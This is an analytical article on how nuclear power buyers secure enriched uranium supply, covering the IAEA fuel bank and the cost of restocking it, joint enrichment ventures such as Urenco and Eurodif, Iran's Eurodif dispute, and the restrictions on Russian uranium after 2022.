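The IAEA describes its stock as 90 tonnes of "low enriched uranium hexafluoride", whereas JAEA gives it as 90 tonnes of uranium. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 90 tonnes of the compound would contain only about 61 tonnes of uranium.

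The IAEA's figure of 90 tonnes must refer to uranium rather than hexafluoride, because the agency received 60 full 30B cylinders. Each holds up to about 2.28 tonnes of hexafluoride, so 60 hold up to 137 tonnes, which contain 92 tonnes of uranium. If the stock were only 90 tonnes of hexafluoride, the cylinders would be about two-thirds full. Russia's 120 tonnes are hexafluoride and contain about 81 tonnes of uranium, so the Russian reserve is smaller than the IAEA's despite its larger figure.

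JAEA equates the 90 tonnes in the IAEA's fuel bank with the fuel for one 1,100-megawatt reactor, evidently meaning a whole core. On that basis, the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor holds about 82 tonnes. Replacing a quarter or a third of it takes 20 to 27 tonnes, so the bank could supply three or four reloads, enough to run one reactor for about three to five years. The IAEA says the bank could power a large city for three years, which is at the lower end of that range.

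### What it would cost to replace

The cost depends on how much natural uranium goes into the enrichment plant and how much work the plant does. To make P tonnes of product, the plant needs F tonnes of natural uranium and leaves T tonnes of depleted uranium, called tails:

F = P · (xp − xt) / (xn − xt)

T = F − P

Here xp, xn and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the natural uranium and the tails. The work, in separative work units (SWU), is

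S = P · V(xp) + T · V(xt) − F · V(xn), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V measures how far a batch of uranium has been separated. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction.

Assume that all 90 tonnes are enriched to 4.95%, the maximum for the bank, and that the tails contain 0.25%. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. The plant then needs about 918 tonnes of natural uranium and leaves 828 tonnes of tails. The values of V are 2.66 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium, so

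S = 90 · 2.66 + 828 · 5.96 − 918 · 4.87 ≈ 704

The quantities are in tonnes, so this equals 704,000 of the usual units, which are based on kilograms. The prices below are round-number assumptions for 2026, not market quotations.

| | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 2.39m pounds of uranium oxide | $80 a pound | $191m |
| Conversion to hexafluoride | 918,000 kg of uranium | $60 a kg | $55m |
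| Enrichment | 704,000 SWU | $200 each | $141m |
| Total | | | $387m |

Each $10 increase in the price of a pound of uranium adds about $24m to the total, and each $10 increase in the price of a unit of enrichment adds $7m. If the stock's average enrichment is 4.5% instead of 4.95%, the total falls to about $346m.

Replacing the IAEA fuel bank's stock would cost more than twice what donors gave for the uranium and its first ten years of storage. The IAEA could not refill the bank from its original funding, so the rule that the recipient pays for restocking is essential. A buyer would have to pay roughly $90m to $120m for one reload, before transport and fabrication. A government under financial sanctions might have the money but be unable to send it.

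### Between the warehouse and the reactor

As Yudin pointed out in 2009, guaranteed enriched uranium does not help buyers immediately, because they still need finished fuel assemblies. The company that cut off the uranium may also be the only one licensed to make those assemblies.

A reserve of finished fuel would have to include many designs, which the World Nuclear Association thought could be expensive. An IAEA presentation outlines a cheaper approach, in which contract clauses take effect after a cut-off and let more fabricators bid for the work. These clauses might release design information or permit another company to use it. They would work only if the alternative fuel had already been tested and licensed, which can take years.

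Even with a willing fabricator, the fuel may arrive too late. Suppose the Director General takes two months to decide, the notice to Kazakhstan takes three, transport takes two and fabrication takes eight, for a total of fifteen months. The host agreement sets the notice period at 90 days, and the other figures are invented. If a reactor had just refuelled and runs for 18 months between refuellings, the new fuel would arrive in time. If it runs for only 12, it would stand idle for three months unless its owner kept spare fuel.

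The route is another weak point. Kazakhstan's promise not to obstruct the uranium covers only its own territory. A buyer cut off by Russia would presumably want its shipment to go through China, and would then depend on China's relations with Russia. The other route, across the Caspian Sea, would need the consent of more governments. The uranium is legally secure in its warehouse, but a transit state could come under the same pressure that led Qatar to freeze Iran's money in 2023.

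The reserves are also small. Ukraine had 15 reactors when Khlopkov wrote, and a fleet of that size, refuelling every 12 to 18 months, needs ten to fifteen reloads a year. The IAEA and Russian stocks together contain enough uranium for six to eight. The bank could supply a country with one or two reactors for years, as long as no one else needed it at the same time. If a large enricher stopped exporting, many buyers would apply at once, and most would get nothing from either stock.

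### Why the reserves remain unused

Nobody appears to have drawn on the IAEA's bank. According to the Ulba plant, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country has requested the stock since it was completed in December 2019. The Times of Central Asia still reported 90 tonnes after IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi visited Kazakhstan in May 2026, though that figure alone would prove little, because a bank that had sold uranium and replaced it would hold the same amount. No withdrawal from the Russian or American reserve is publicly known. A withdrawal from the Russian reserve at Angarsk would be hard to keep secret, since the Director General would have to request it.

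Supporters can take this as a success. A supplier that knows its customer can get uranium elsewhere has less to gain from a cut-off and may not try one. The bank would then go unused because it had prevented cut-offs.

But political cut-offs were already rare before any reserve existed, and the market had absorbed other kinds of interruption. The World Nuclear Association mentions a fire at an Australian uranium producer, a flooded mine in Canada, trouble at conversion plants and bad weather that delayed Russian exports. John Ritch, then head of the association, doubted in 2010 that the bank would ever have a customer. World Nuclear News quotes him as saying that nobody had described a case in which governments denied fuel to a country that was keeping its commitments, and the country then turned "to the same governments" for fuel through the IAEA.

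Ritch's objection is a little too strong, because the governments that funded the bank no longer own the uranium and have no separate veto over each release. But he is right that a buyer refused by every seller is unlikely to have a clean record and a dispute with only one country. A buyer with only one such dispute can usually find another seller and doesn't need the bank.

Seven years without a cut-off is too short a period to show which explanation is correct. Suppose that without the bank an eligible country would be cut off about once every twenty years. The chance of seeing no cut-off in seven years would then be 70%. If the bank deterred half of the cut-offs, the chance would be 84%, which is only slightly higher. Even 44 years without a cut-off would be only about three times as likely with deterrence as without it.

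Given its size, the fuel bank's stock could more plausibly deter a supplier from putting pressure on a country with few reactors. The reserve at Oskemen could fuel one reactor for three to five years, longer than many governments stay in office, but a supplier could largely ignore it when pressing a country with fifteen reactors. The bank's sponsors also hoped to influence decisions about building enrichment plants, but the one-reactor countries with the most to gain from the guarantee also had the weakest economic case for enriching their own uranium.

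## Owning a share of the producer

A buyer that trusts neither another company's promise nor a small reserve can buy a share of the company that enriches its uranium. The share usually gives the buyer a right to part of the output, and may give it a vote. Unlike a fuel bank, a share also offers some protection from high prices, because a company that charges more for enrichment can pay larger dividends.

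A buyer that owns a share of the producer puts its capital at risk as well as its fuel. The invented buyer from earlier would lose $1bn in a cut-off and faces a 15% chance of one each year, so its expected loss is $150m a year. If it also owned a $200m stake that it would forfeit in a cut-off, its expected loss would rise to $180m a year. The stake would reduce the buyer's expected loss only if it brought the yearly chance of a cut-off below 12.5%.

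Owning a share of the producer is most likely to protect a buyer's supply while the company still needs money. A company planning a plant wants investors and assured customers, and will offer them good terms. Once the plant is running on its soil, the host country can sell the output to others. A buyer that invests to escape dependence on a supplier can therefore become dependent again, as a shareholder.

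### Four ways to share a plant

Governments have tried three designs for a jointly owned enrichment company, and Germany proposed a fourth.

| | Who holds the technology | Who votes | Where the plant stands | Who can stop a shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | The three governments on political questions, each with a veto | In all three countries, and later in the United States | The government of the country where the plant stands; for sales to outsiders, any of the three |
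| Eurodif | France | The shareholders, with a French majority from 1980 | France | France |
| Angarsk centre | Russia | The shareholders, with a Russian majority | Siberia | Russia |
| German plan | An existing enrichment company, in sealed units | The states that pay for the plant; the IAEA on the release of fuel | On land that a host state places under IAEA administration | The IAEA in law; the host state if it seizes the plant or blocks the route |

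#### Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each developed centrifuges before they combined their work under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. A Joint Committee of the three governments deals with political matters such as safeguards, the transfer of technology and the location of plants, while the company's managers run the business. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, published in 1983 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that each government has a veto on the committee.

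The veto has affected customers outside the group. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Scheinman 2004, first published in 1981) reports that Dutch objections to the sale of Urenco's uranium to Brazil forced West Germany to negotiate a revised agreement, which would place any plutonium from the used fuel in international storage. Scheinman counts this as a success for non-proliferation. For Brazil, it meant that two more governments could hold up its fuel. If each of three governments independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sale, the chance that at least one objects is about 14%.

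The partners had less to fear, but joint ownership was only part of the reason. They originally planned to own every plant in equal shares and to use a single type of centrifuge. None wanted to abandon its own design, so in 1974 they let each partner keep its own. They also raised the host country's share of the financing, first to two thirds and then to 90%. By 1981 each partner had, or could build, a plant at home that it mostly owned. This gave it a more secure supply than a third of a plant abroad would have.

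Sharing technology also made it easier to steal. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, points out that A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and passed them to Iran and Libya, among others. Urenco's American plant, by contrast, is a "black box", meaning the host country has no access to the technology inside.

#### Eurodif

France chose the black-box approach from the start. Its process, gaseous diffusion, forces uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. A diffusion plant has to be very large to be profitable, so France needed partners to contribute capital and guarantee sales. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the early discussions but left in 1973, preferring centrifuges. Belgium, Italy and Spain stayed, as did Sweden for a time.

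Each shareholder could take enriched uranium in proportion to its capital, but France did not share the barrier technology. Scheinman thought the partners still had the information they needed to vote sensibly, but Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* argues that partners without access to the technology would struggle to judge, for example, whether to invest in a new process. Both may be right, since a shareholder can understand the accounts without being able to evaluate the enrichment technology.

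The partners fought hardest over where to build. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, Genton (1980) concedes that the Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one economically and technically, and that Italy offered larger tax breaks. France won because its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was promoting the project and owned the process. Orders to French companies made up three quarters of the plant's 15 billion franc cost. The foreign shareholders still ran the political risks of having a crucial link in their fuel supply abroad, which Genton says France avoided by hosting the plant.

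Their shares also obliged them to buy enrichment. Italy originally held 25% of Eurodif and had to take and pay for a matching amount, but its reactor programme fell behind and it could not use that much. In 1980 the French fuel company Cogema took over part of Italy's holding, which left Italy with 16.25% and gave Cogema a majority stake in Eurodif. An ordinary customer might have negotiated a delay, but Italy had to find a buyer for some of its shares.

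#### Angarsk and the German plan

Russia set up the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007, on the site that also houses its fuel reserve. Kazakhstan and Ukraine bought shares, and Armenia followed. Yudin wrote in 2011 that the centre offered its partners guaranteed access to enriched uranium or a share of the profits. The partners get no access to the enrichment technology. Russia kept 70% of the shares, so the other three could not outvote it even together.

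This suits a country that has good relations with Russia and does not want to enrich uranium itself. Ukraine, however, stopped buying Russian fuel after Russia invaded in 2022, and its shares in a Siberian company cannot have been much help to it then. The problem was that a government at war with the shareholder controlled both the plant and the export licence, and better company rules would hardly have prevented that.

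Germany proposed a plan in 2006 and 2007 to solve the host problem. A country would cede administration of a piece of land to the IAEA, and a group of states would pay for a commercial enrichment plant there. An existing enrichment company would supply the centrifuges in sealed units. The IAEA would apply agreed criteria to decide who received fuel, so no supplier's government could refuse an export licence.

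Nobody has built such a plant. The host would have to give up authority over part of its territory, but the site would depend on the host for roads, electricity and protection. In 2005, the IAEA's experts warned about joint plants in general that a host could expel the foreign staff, leave the NPT and run the plant alone. A treaty can make the land legally extraterritorial, but the host's police and army would still be the nearest forces.

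### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran is the best-known example of a country that owned part of an enrichment company but received no fuel from it. Most of the facts are well documented, partly because the dispute lasted ten years in the French courts.

In 1974 Iran and France agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. According to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), two agreements of 23 February 1975 committed Iran to lend $1bn to the CEA, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Another agreement gave Iran control of 10% of Eurodif's capital and the right to 10% of its enriched uranium. Sweden had just given up a 10% share. Iran held its share through Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif and was owned 60% by Cogema and 40% by Iran.

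Iran's entitlement would have been enough to fuel about ten reactors of 900 megawatts, since Eurodif's plant was designed to supply about a hundred. Iran also took 20% of Coredif, a company that the same partners set up in 1975 to study a second plant, according to a 1977 US report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. In 1977 Iran paid another $180m in advance for enrichment.

Iran was the first to stop meeting its obligations. After the revolution of 1979, the new government had little interest in nuclear power. It stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments, and in June it announced that it would abandon the nuclear programme and take no enriched uranium. Eurodif had not yet missed a delivery to Iran, because the first was not due until January 1981.

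Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze the money that the CEA owed Iran. In October 1979 the court froze up to nine billion francs, roughly what Eurodif expected to lose between 1981 and 1990. Iran argued that a court could not seize a foreign state's assets. An appeal court agreed in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that judgment two years later. A second appeal court upheld the freeze in 1986, and in March 1989 the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's last appeal, ruling that Iran had provided the money for a commercial activity.

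In this deal the buyer had provided the hostage. The loan gave the French companies something to seize when Iran walked away, but Iran held nothing comparable that it could have seized if France had refused to deliver.

The two governments meanwhile looked for a settlement. France repaid $330m of the loan, and in May 1987 Iran's parliament approved international arbitration over the dispute, as MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reported. The governments were close to a final agreement in July 1991 when Iran unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused to supply it.

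The governments settled at the end of that year, but Iran did not get the uranium under the settlement. Arms Control Today reports that Iran was reimbursed a total of $1.6bn, including interest, and that French firms were compensated for their losses, partly by an export insurance company. American consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so on these figures the reimbursement bought roughly a third less than the money Iran had lent. Iran remained a shareholder, but Eurodif never delivered any fuel to it.

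#### What each side claims

Iran maintains that it had paid for part of the plant, still owned its shares and had a right to the product. It treats the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990, which is consistent with Eurodif claiming damages only for losses up to that year. But the Court of Cassation's account links Iran's entitlement to its shareholding, and Iran still had the shares in 1991, so its request had some basis.

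After the settlement, Iran's claim was weaker. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". If that is accurate, Iran accepted money in place of fuel and kept only a financial investment. Sofidif's only remaining activities were sitting on Eurodif's supervisory board and passing on its dividends.

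Iran later lost the use of the dividends too. In December 2006 UN Security Council resolution 1737 froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and in 2007 France refused to let Sofidif pay the organisation. A supply guarantee would not have protected Iran against this either, because it was a non-proliferation measure. The plant closed in 2012.

It is harder to say whether the 1991 refusal was political. Western sanctions on Iran were already in force, and French officials probably had no wish to send it uranium, regardless of the contract. But Iran had also cancelled its orders and spent a decade in litigation with the seller, and many companies would have declined to resume supplying such a customer. The refusal did not leave a reactor without fuel, because Iran's first power reactor, at Bushehr, did not start up until 2011.

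Iranian officials nevertheless made Eurodif central to their argument for enriching at home. When Russia offered Iran a joint venture on Russian soil in the mid-2000s, Arms Control Today cited Eurodif as a possible reason for Iran's reluctance. The history supports the officials' point that a shareholder without control of the site could not turn its shares into fuel. It is much weaker evidence that France betrayed a faithful partner, since Iran repudiated the deal 12 years before France refused to deliver.

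### Pooling the buyers

Iran had to negotiate with France alone, but nuclear operators in the European Union have an agency that could, in principle, bargain for all of them. It is the closest thing fuel buyers have to a medieval merchant guild. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created this Supply Agency and gave it the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear materials, whether the seller is inside or outside the EU, and an option to buy what EU producers make.

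The agency has used these powers sparingly. Since its early years, it has let electricity companies choose their suppliers and negotiate the terms before it signs the contract. When a customer provides its own uranium for enrichment, the parties need only notify the agency. France argued that the treaty's supply rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. In the 1990s a Portuguese uranium producer wanted the agency to find buyers for its unsold stock. The agency declined to displace cheaper imports, and the courts sided with the agency.

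The agency has intervened to limit dependence on one source. In 1994 it refused to give unconditional approval to a German operator's purchase of uranium from the former Soviet Union, which it could do because no contract of that kind is valid without its signature. The operator sued and lost. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed using the same power to restrict new contracts for Russian material. Russia's share of enrichment deliveries to the EU had hardly fallen by the end of that year, which suggests that such a tool works slowly in a market with long contracts.

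Negotiating as a group has sometimes brought better terms. Euratom conceded less than Japan did to end the Canadian embargo of 1977. Its size probably helped, but so did its members' stocks of fuel. But the members do not always want the same thing, and operators that are happy with a cheap supplier have little reason to let the Euratom Supply Agency choose their suppliers.

### What keeps partners together

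Governments founded Urenco and Eurodif to obtain enrichment on good terms and depend less on the United States, and any benefit to non-proliferation was incidental. Drawing on these European ventures, Scheinman argued that a venture must make basic economic sense to begin and to survive, unless its members have some other compelling reason to keep it. A non-proliferation purpose alone would not persuade most members to pay for an expensive plant. Later sponsors of joint plants have often neglected this lesson.

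Scheinman gives the example of Eurochemic, a joint European company that reprocessed spent fuel. It trained its members in the technology, they built larger plants of their own, and it stopped reprocessing in 1974. He regards it as a success because its purpose was training. But a sponsor that wants to prevent the spread of a technology would be unlikely to copy it. None of the ventures he studied required members to give up developing the technology themselves.

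The United States twice tried to start such a venture for other countries. Its 1971 offer of enrichment technology required the Europeans to commit to building a plant before they could see the information they needed to judge it. Scheinman says they called this buying "a pig in a poke". A more generous offer in 1974 also attracted little interest, partly because Urenco and Eurodif were under way by then and the buyers had a commercial solution.

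Iran's experience partly supports Scheinman's lesson. Iran and France had a common commercial interest in 1975, when Iran wanted fuel for a large reactor programme and France wanted capital. That interest disappeared when Iran cancelled the reactors. In 1991, however, Iran wanted to buy uranium and Eurodif had some to sell, but the French government still refused. A shared commercial interest may be necessary, but it is not enough when a government has other reasons to refuse.

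Scheinman also doubted that the European experience would transfer easily to countries with less in common. If each region had only one or two plants, he expected serious disputes over where to put them, especially if all of them were in industrialised countries. Yudin notes that by 2011 no country with enrichment technology had seriously considered turning its own plants into joint ones, which made it awkward to ask others to accept joint ownership.

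### A consortium that includes Iran

Negotiators returned to joint ownership in 2025, when American and Iranian officials discussed a regional enrichment consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Iran could have said it still took part in enrichment, while its neighbours and the United States would have had some control over the plant. But the American and Iranian governments disagreed about where to put the plant. The United States wanted enrichment in Iran to end, at least eventually, and Iranian officials would consider a consortium only if it enriched uranium in Iran. They had not settled the question when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

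The idea came up again in early 2026, but reports conflict on whether Iran proposed it. According to VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, the Guardian reported discussions about linking Iran's domestic enrichment to an international consortium, but also quoted Iranian sources who denied that anyone had raised the subject. Tiền Phong's *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga* reported that Iranian officials had suggested an enrichment pause of up to three years and a regional consortium to make fuel plates. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied offering such a pause.

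In April, Ali Nikzad, a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, described a different consortium. He said that Iran had agreed to dilute 450 kilograms of enriched uranium through a consortium inside Iran that the United States and Saudi Arabia would join, but that the Americans had then backed out (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026). This is one politician's account, and even if it is correct, a consortium that dilutes an existing stock would not assure anybody's future fuel supply.

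By September, the reported negotiations were about Iran's stock of enriched uranium. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) cites sources who say that Iran offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has insisted the uranium will stay in the country. No government had announced an agreement on an enrichment consortium by early October 2026.

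The dispute over the site is hard to settle because the host government has the final say in a crisis. If the plant were in Iran, the government could expel the other partners' staff and keep the centrifuges. If it were in a Gulf state, Iran would again own part of a plant that another government could order to stop deliveries. France gave much the same reason for wanting Eurodif on its own soil. In an earlier search for a compromise, Iran reportedly offered in 2006 to let France oversee enrichment on Iranian soil. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Ministry Spokesperson on Iran's Proposal for French Oversight* (2006) repeated in response that Iran should first suspend enrichment.

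Some arrangements would divide the risk. The partners could put a sealed plant in Iran and ship each batch of enriched uranium abroad for fabrication, so that Iran never held much of it. Iran could still seize the plant, but the centrifuges would be harder to copy, and the partners could perhaps design them to shut down if anyone tampered with them. Alternatively, the plant could be abroad while Iran kept several years' worth of finished fuel at home. Iran would then have a reserve of fuel in a dispute with the host country, and fuel assemblies would be harder to misuse than enriched gas. But Iran would have to give up enrichment on its own soil, which it has refused to do.

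The commercial case is also weak. Iran has one large power reactor in operation, which Russia fuels, the Emirates have four, and Saudi Arabia has none. At the rate Genton gives for Eurodif's customers, those five reactors would need about 800,000 separative work units a year, less than a tenth of Eurodif's capacity. Centrifuge plants can cover their costs at a smaller scale than diffusion plants, but the Emirates can already buy from established enrichers and have promised the United States not to enrich at home. Iran's neighbours would invest mainly to monitor Iran, and might lose interest if they found a cheaper way to do that.

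## Competition among nuclear suppliers as a guarantee

The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment by law in 2009, before the IAEA had approved any fuel bank and without owning a share in an enrichment plant. It planned to buy from several competing companies, which the nuclear industry considers the best protection for a buyer. In 2011 the World Nuclear Association claimed that no disruption of supply had ever led to a loss of electricity generation.

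The association represents companies that sell fuel, and the disruptions it listed were mostly accidents and bad weather. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test because it set the largest seller of enrichment against the governments of many of its customers.

### How a utility protects itself

An electricity company can divide its purchases among several sellers, sign contracts that expire at different times and keep fuel in stock. In *Security of supply for nuclear materials and services*, Hübel (2025) presents the advice of the Euratom Supply Agency, which he heads. The agency advises companies to use several suppliers at every stage of the fuel chain and to check where their uranium was mined as well as who sold it.

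American reactor operators bought uranium from 11 sellers and enrichment from four in 2025, according to the *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), a survey by the US Energy Information Administration. They received 87% of their uranium under long-term contracts, at an average of $55.91 a pound. The rest, mostly bought in single deliveries, cost $76.01 a pound. Their contracts often set a minimum and a maximum quantity, so an operator can take more from one seller if another fails to deliver.

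At the end of the year, the operators owned nearly three times as much uranium as they had loaded into their reactors that year. Some of it was still being processed, so they had less than that to spare. In *Fully Fueled*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Price and Ahn (2025) put a typical stockpile at one to three years' supply.

These measures reinforce one another. Suppose a utility buys half its enriched uranium from one company and a quarter from each of two others. It can order 20% more under each contract and keeps a year's supply in stock. If the largest supplier stops deliveries, the other two can provide 60% of what the utility needs, and the stock covers the remaining 40% for two and a half years. If one of the smaller suppliers also stopped deliveries, the stock would last about 17 months. With the same stock and only one supplier, the utility would run out a year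 after deliveries stopped.

These measures protect the utility whether a fire or an embargo stops deliveries, because nobody has to rule on the cause. Each supplier also has a reason to keep delivering, because it risks losing the utility's future orders if it stops.

### The Emirates' first fuel contracts

The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company that developed the Barakah nuclear plant, chose six nuclear fuel suppliers for the plant's first 15 years of operation. ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012) valued the contracts at about $3bn.

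| Supplier | Natural uranium | Conversion | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areva (France) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tenex (Russia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urenco (Britain) | | | Yes |
| ConverDyn (United States) | | Yes | |
| Rio Tinto (Britain) | Yes | | |
| Uranium One (Canada) | Yes | | |

Tenex, the export company of Russia's Rosatom, was to supply about half of the Emirates' enriched uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Bilateral secures UAE fuel supply*. Rosatom also held a majority stake in Uranium One by then, so the Emirates depended on Russia more than it appears from the list of countries.

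ENEC gave the volume as electricity, up to 450 million megawatt-hours. Generating that much would take about 1,100 tonnes of enriched uranium, if the reactors turn 35% of their heat into electricity and get 50,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne, as is typical. Tenex's half would be roughly 540 tonnes. The IAEA bank's 90 tonnes would run all four reactors for about ten months.

The contracts probably left part of the demand uncovered. If four 1,400-megawatt reactors had started when ENEC then expected and run at 90% of capacity, they would have produced nearly 600 million megawatt-hours by the end of the 15 years. ENEC said it would return to the market from time to time for better prices and more security. This gave sellers a reason to keep competing for its business, although ENEC might have had to buy the rest of its fuel during a crisis.

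All the enriched uranium was to go to a single fabricator, KEPCO Nuclear Fuels of South Korea, which belonged to the consortium building the plant. ENEC's three enrichers could not have helped if the fabricator had stopped deliveries.

### Russia's package of reactor and fuel

Suppliers offer secure fuel partly because it helps them sell reactors, and a reactor's owner then buys fuel for decades. The Emirates' fuel contracts work out at about $6.70 per megawatt-hour, excluding fabrication. At that price, a 1,200-megawatt reactor would bring its fuel supplier about $63m a year, or $3.8bn over 60 years. The supplier's government also gains a long political relationship with the buyer.

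Russia offers to build the reactor, fuel it throughout its life and, in many cases, take back the spent fuel. Under American agreements, customers arrange their own fuel supply with companies. Price and Ahn want the United States to compete harder, and they worry that Russia's customers will become vulnerable to political pressure. They also note that the Russian agreements do not restrict enrichment or reprocessing. A buyer can therefore accept Russian fuel without giving up the right to its own enrichment or reprocessing plant.

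Some buyers may care more about the supplier taking back spent fuel than about the promise of new fuel. Saiful Hoque, a former Bangladeshi ambassador to Russia, said that his country chose Russia because nobody else had agreed to take the spent fuel back. A country with one or two reactors may have nowhere suitable to store the waste permanently. Returning the fuel also helps non-proliferation, because it removes plutonium that the buyer could otherwise extract.

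In April 2026 Rosatom was building 20 reactors in seven foreign countries, according to *Rosatom 2025*, a report for the Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona (Nikitin and Gorchakov 2026). If all 20 used Russian fuel bought at the Emirates' price, it would cost up to $1.25bn a year, about as much as the EU and the United States together spent on Russian enriched uranium in 2025. Russia could therefore lose its Western customers and still have a large fuel business.

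At Akkuyu in Turkey, Rosatom is also the main investor. It will own at least 51% of the four-reactor plant and expects to recover the cost, which it puts at $24–25bn, by selling electricity. This gives Turkey some protection that most fuel buyers lack, because Rosatom would lose its income from the plant if Russia withheld the fuel. A cut-off would still hurt Turkey, which expects the plant to meet up to 10% of its electricity demand.

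A buyer of the whole package is also exposed to the supplier's disputes with other governments. Rosatom originally planned to have Turkey's Akkuyu plant running by 2023. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western companies including Siemens refused to deliver equipment, and in 2025 Turkish media reported a long delay to about $7bn of financing. The first reactor was still not in operation in January 2026, partly because of these disputes, even though Turkey itself had not quarrelled with Rosatom.

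### The United States and Russia restrict the same trade

President Biden signed the US ban on Russian low-enriched uranium in May 2024, and it took effect that August. The law lets the Department of Energy waive the ban when a buyer has no workable alternative or when imports serve the national interest. It caps the amount that can be imported under waivers each year and ends all waivers on 1 January 2028.

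Russia restricted its own exports to the United States in November 2024. Tenex told the American fuel company Centrus that Tenex had lost its general export licence and would need a separate one for each shipment. It also warned American customers of possible *force majeure*, events that would excuse it from delivering, according to *США остаются зависимыми от российского урана перед полным запретом импорта*, an article in the Ukrainian newspaper Слово based on Bloomberg's reporting.

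Either government could now stop a shipment, yet the trade grew. Nikitin and Gorchakov used customs data to compare imports with the legal limits:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US imports of Russian enriched uranium | 334.9 tonnes | 400.3 tonnes |
| Limit under the waivers | 476.5 tonnes | 470.4 tonnes |
| Value of imports | $624m | $1,027m |

Russia provided 26% of the enrichment that American operators bought in 2025, more than American plants did. Its share had been 17% ten years earlier, according to The Insider's *Россия остается крупнейшим поставщиком обогащенного урана в США*. American operators could not easily replace this supply, and Russia presumably wanted the income.

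Congress made another exception in a 2026 sanctions law, which lets the president impose tariffs of up to 100% on leading importers of Russian oil and gas but exempts American imports of low-enriched uranium. The Indian Express' *Doublespeak in US sanctions law* criticises the inconsistency. The exemption also suggests that a supplier keeps considerable bargaining power while its customer is still building a replacement.

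The EU had not banned Russian enriched uranium by June 2026. Russia's share of EU enrichment fell from 38% in 2023 to about 24% in 2024, and much less in 2025. S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) reports that European plants raised their share from 64% to 72.9% in 2025. Imports from Russia jumped again in early 2026, though analysts attributed this to the timing of a few large deliveries.

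Other stages changed more slowly. Rosatom was still the EU's largest single supplier of conversion in 2024, with 22% of the market, according to the blogger vaee in *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. Russia supplied about 16% of the EU's natural uranium in both 2024 and 2025.

Buyers paid high prices for this continuity. Conversion and enrichment prices almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, according to EU Monitor. American operators paid an average of $108.70 per unit of enrichment in 2025, 11% more than the year before. A formal guarantee would not have protected buyers from these increases, since the IAEA's bank also sells at market prices.

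#### Why the formal reserves played no visible part

The reserves apparently stayed unused throughout. The IAEA's bank was never likely to help American operators, because it requires comprehensive safeguards, which the United States does not have as a nuclear-weapon state, and because the buyers' own government imposed the first restriction. European operators did not qualify either, because they could still find other sellers.

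The IAEA's stock was also too small to replace a major supplier for long. Russia sold American operators about 3.28 million units of enrichment in 2025, and the stock could have replaced those sales for only 11 weeks. Even without counting enrichment, the operators' own uranium was worth about $6.9bn at the average price they paid that year, nearly 18 times the cost of replacing the IAEA's stock.

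This supports the industry's claim, but governments helped companies manage the disruption. Reactors kept running partly because governments made exceptions to their own restrictions. The American government granted waivers, and in January 2026 it also awarded $2.7bn to expand enrichment.

### Replacement fuel for Russian-designed reactors

Most European operators could buy fuel from at least two companies, but those with Russian-designed VVERs depended on one, according to EU Monitor.

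A new fabricator has to design fuel assemblies that can sit beside the existing supplier's. Operators usually test a few assemblies first, and the national regulator must license the design. The operator then replaces part of the core at each refuelling, so the two companies' assemblies share the reactor for several years. Bulgaria first loaded Westinghouse fuel into its Kozloduy 5 reactor in mid-2024, and by April 2026 that fuel filled half of the core.

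Westinghouse (2026) described its progress in each country that April:

| Country | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ukraine | Westinghouse fuel in all nine reactors that Ukraine still operates; no other fuel from 2028 |
| Finland | Fuel delivered in 2024 and running in Loviisa 2 |
| Bulgaria | Half of the core at Kozloduy 5; test assemblies planned for Kozloduy 6 |
| Czech Republic | First deliveries for both plants in 2025; loading to follow licensing |
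| Slovakia | Licensing under way |
| Hungary | Licensing begun; first delivery planned for 2028 |

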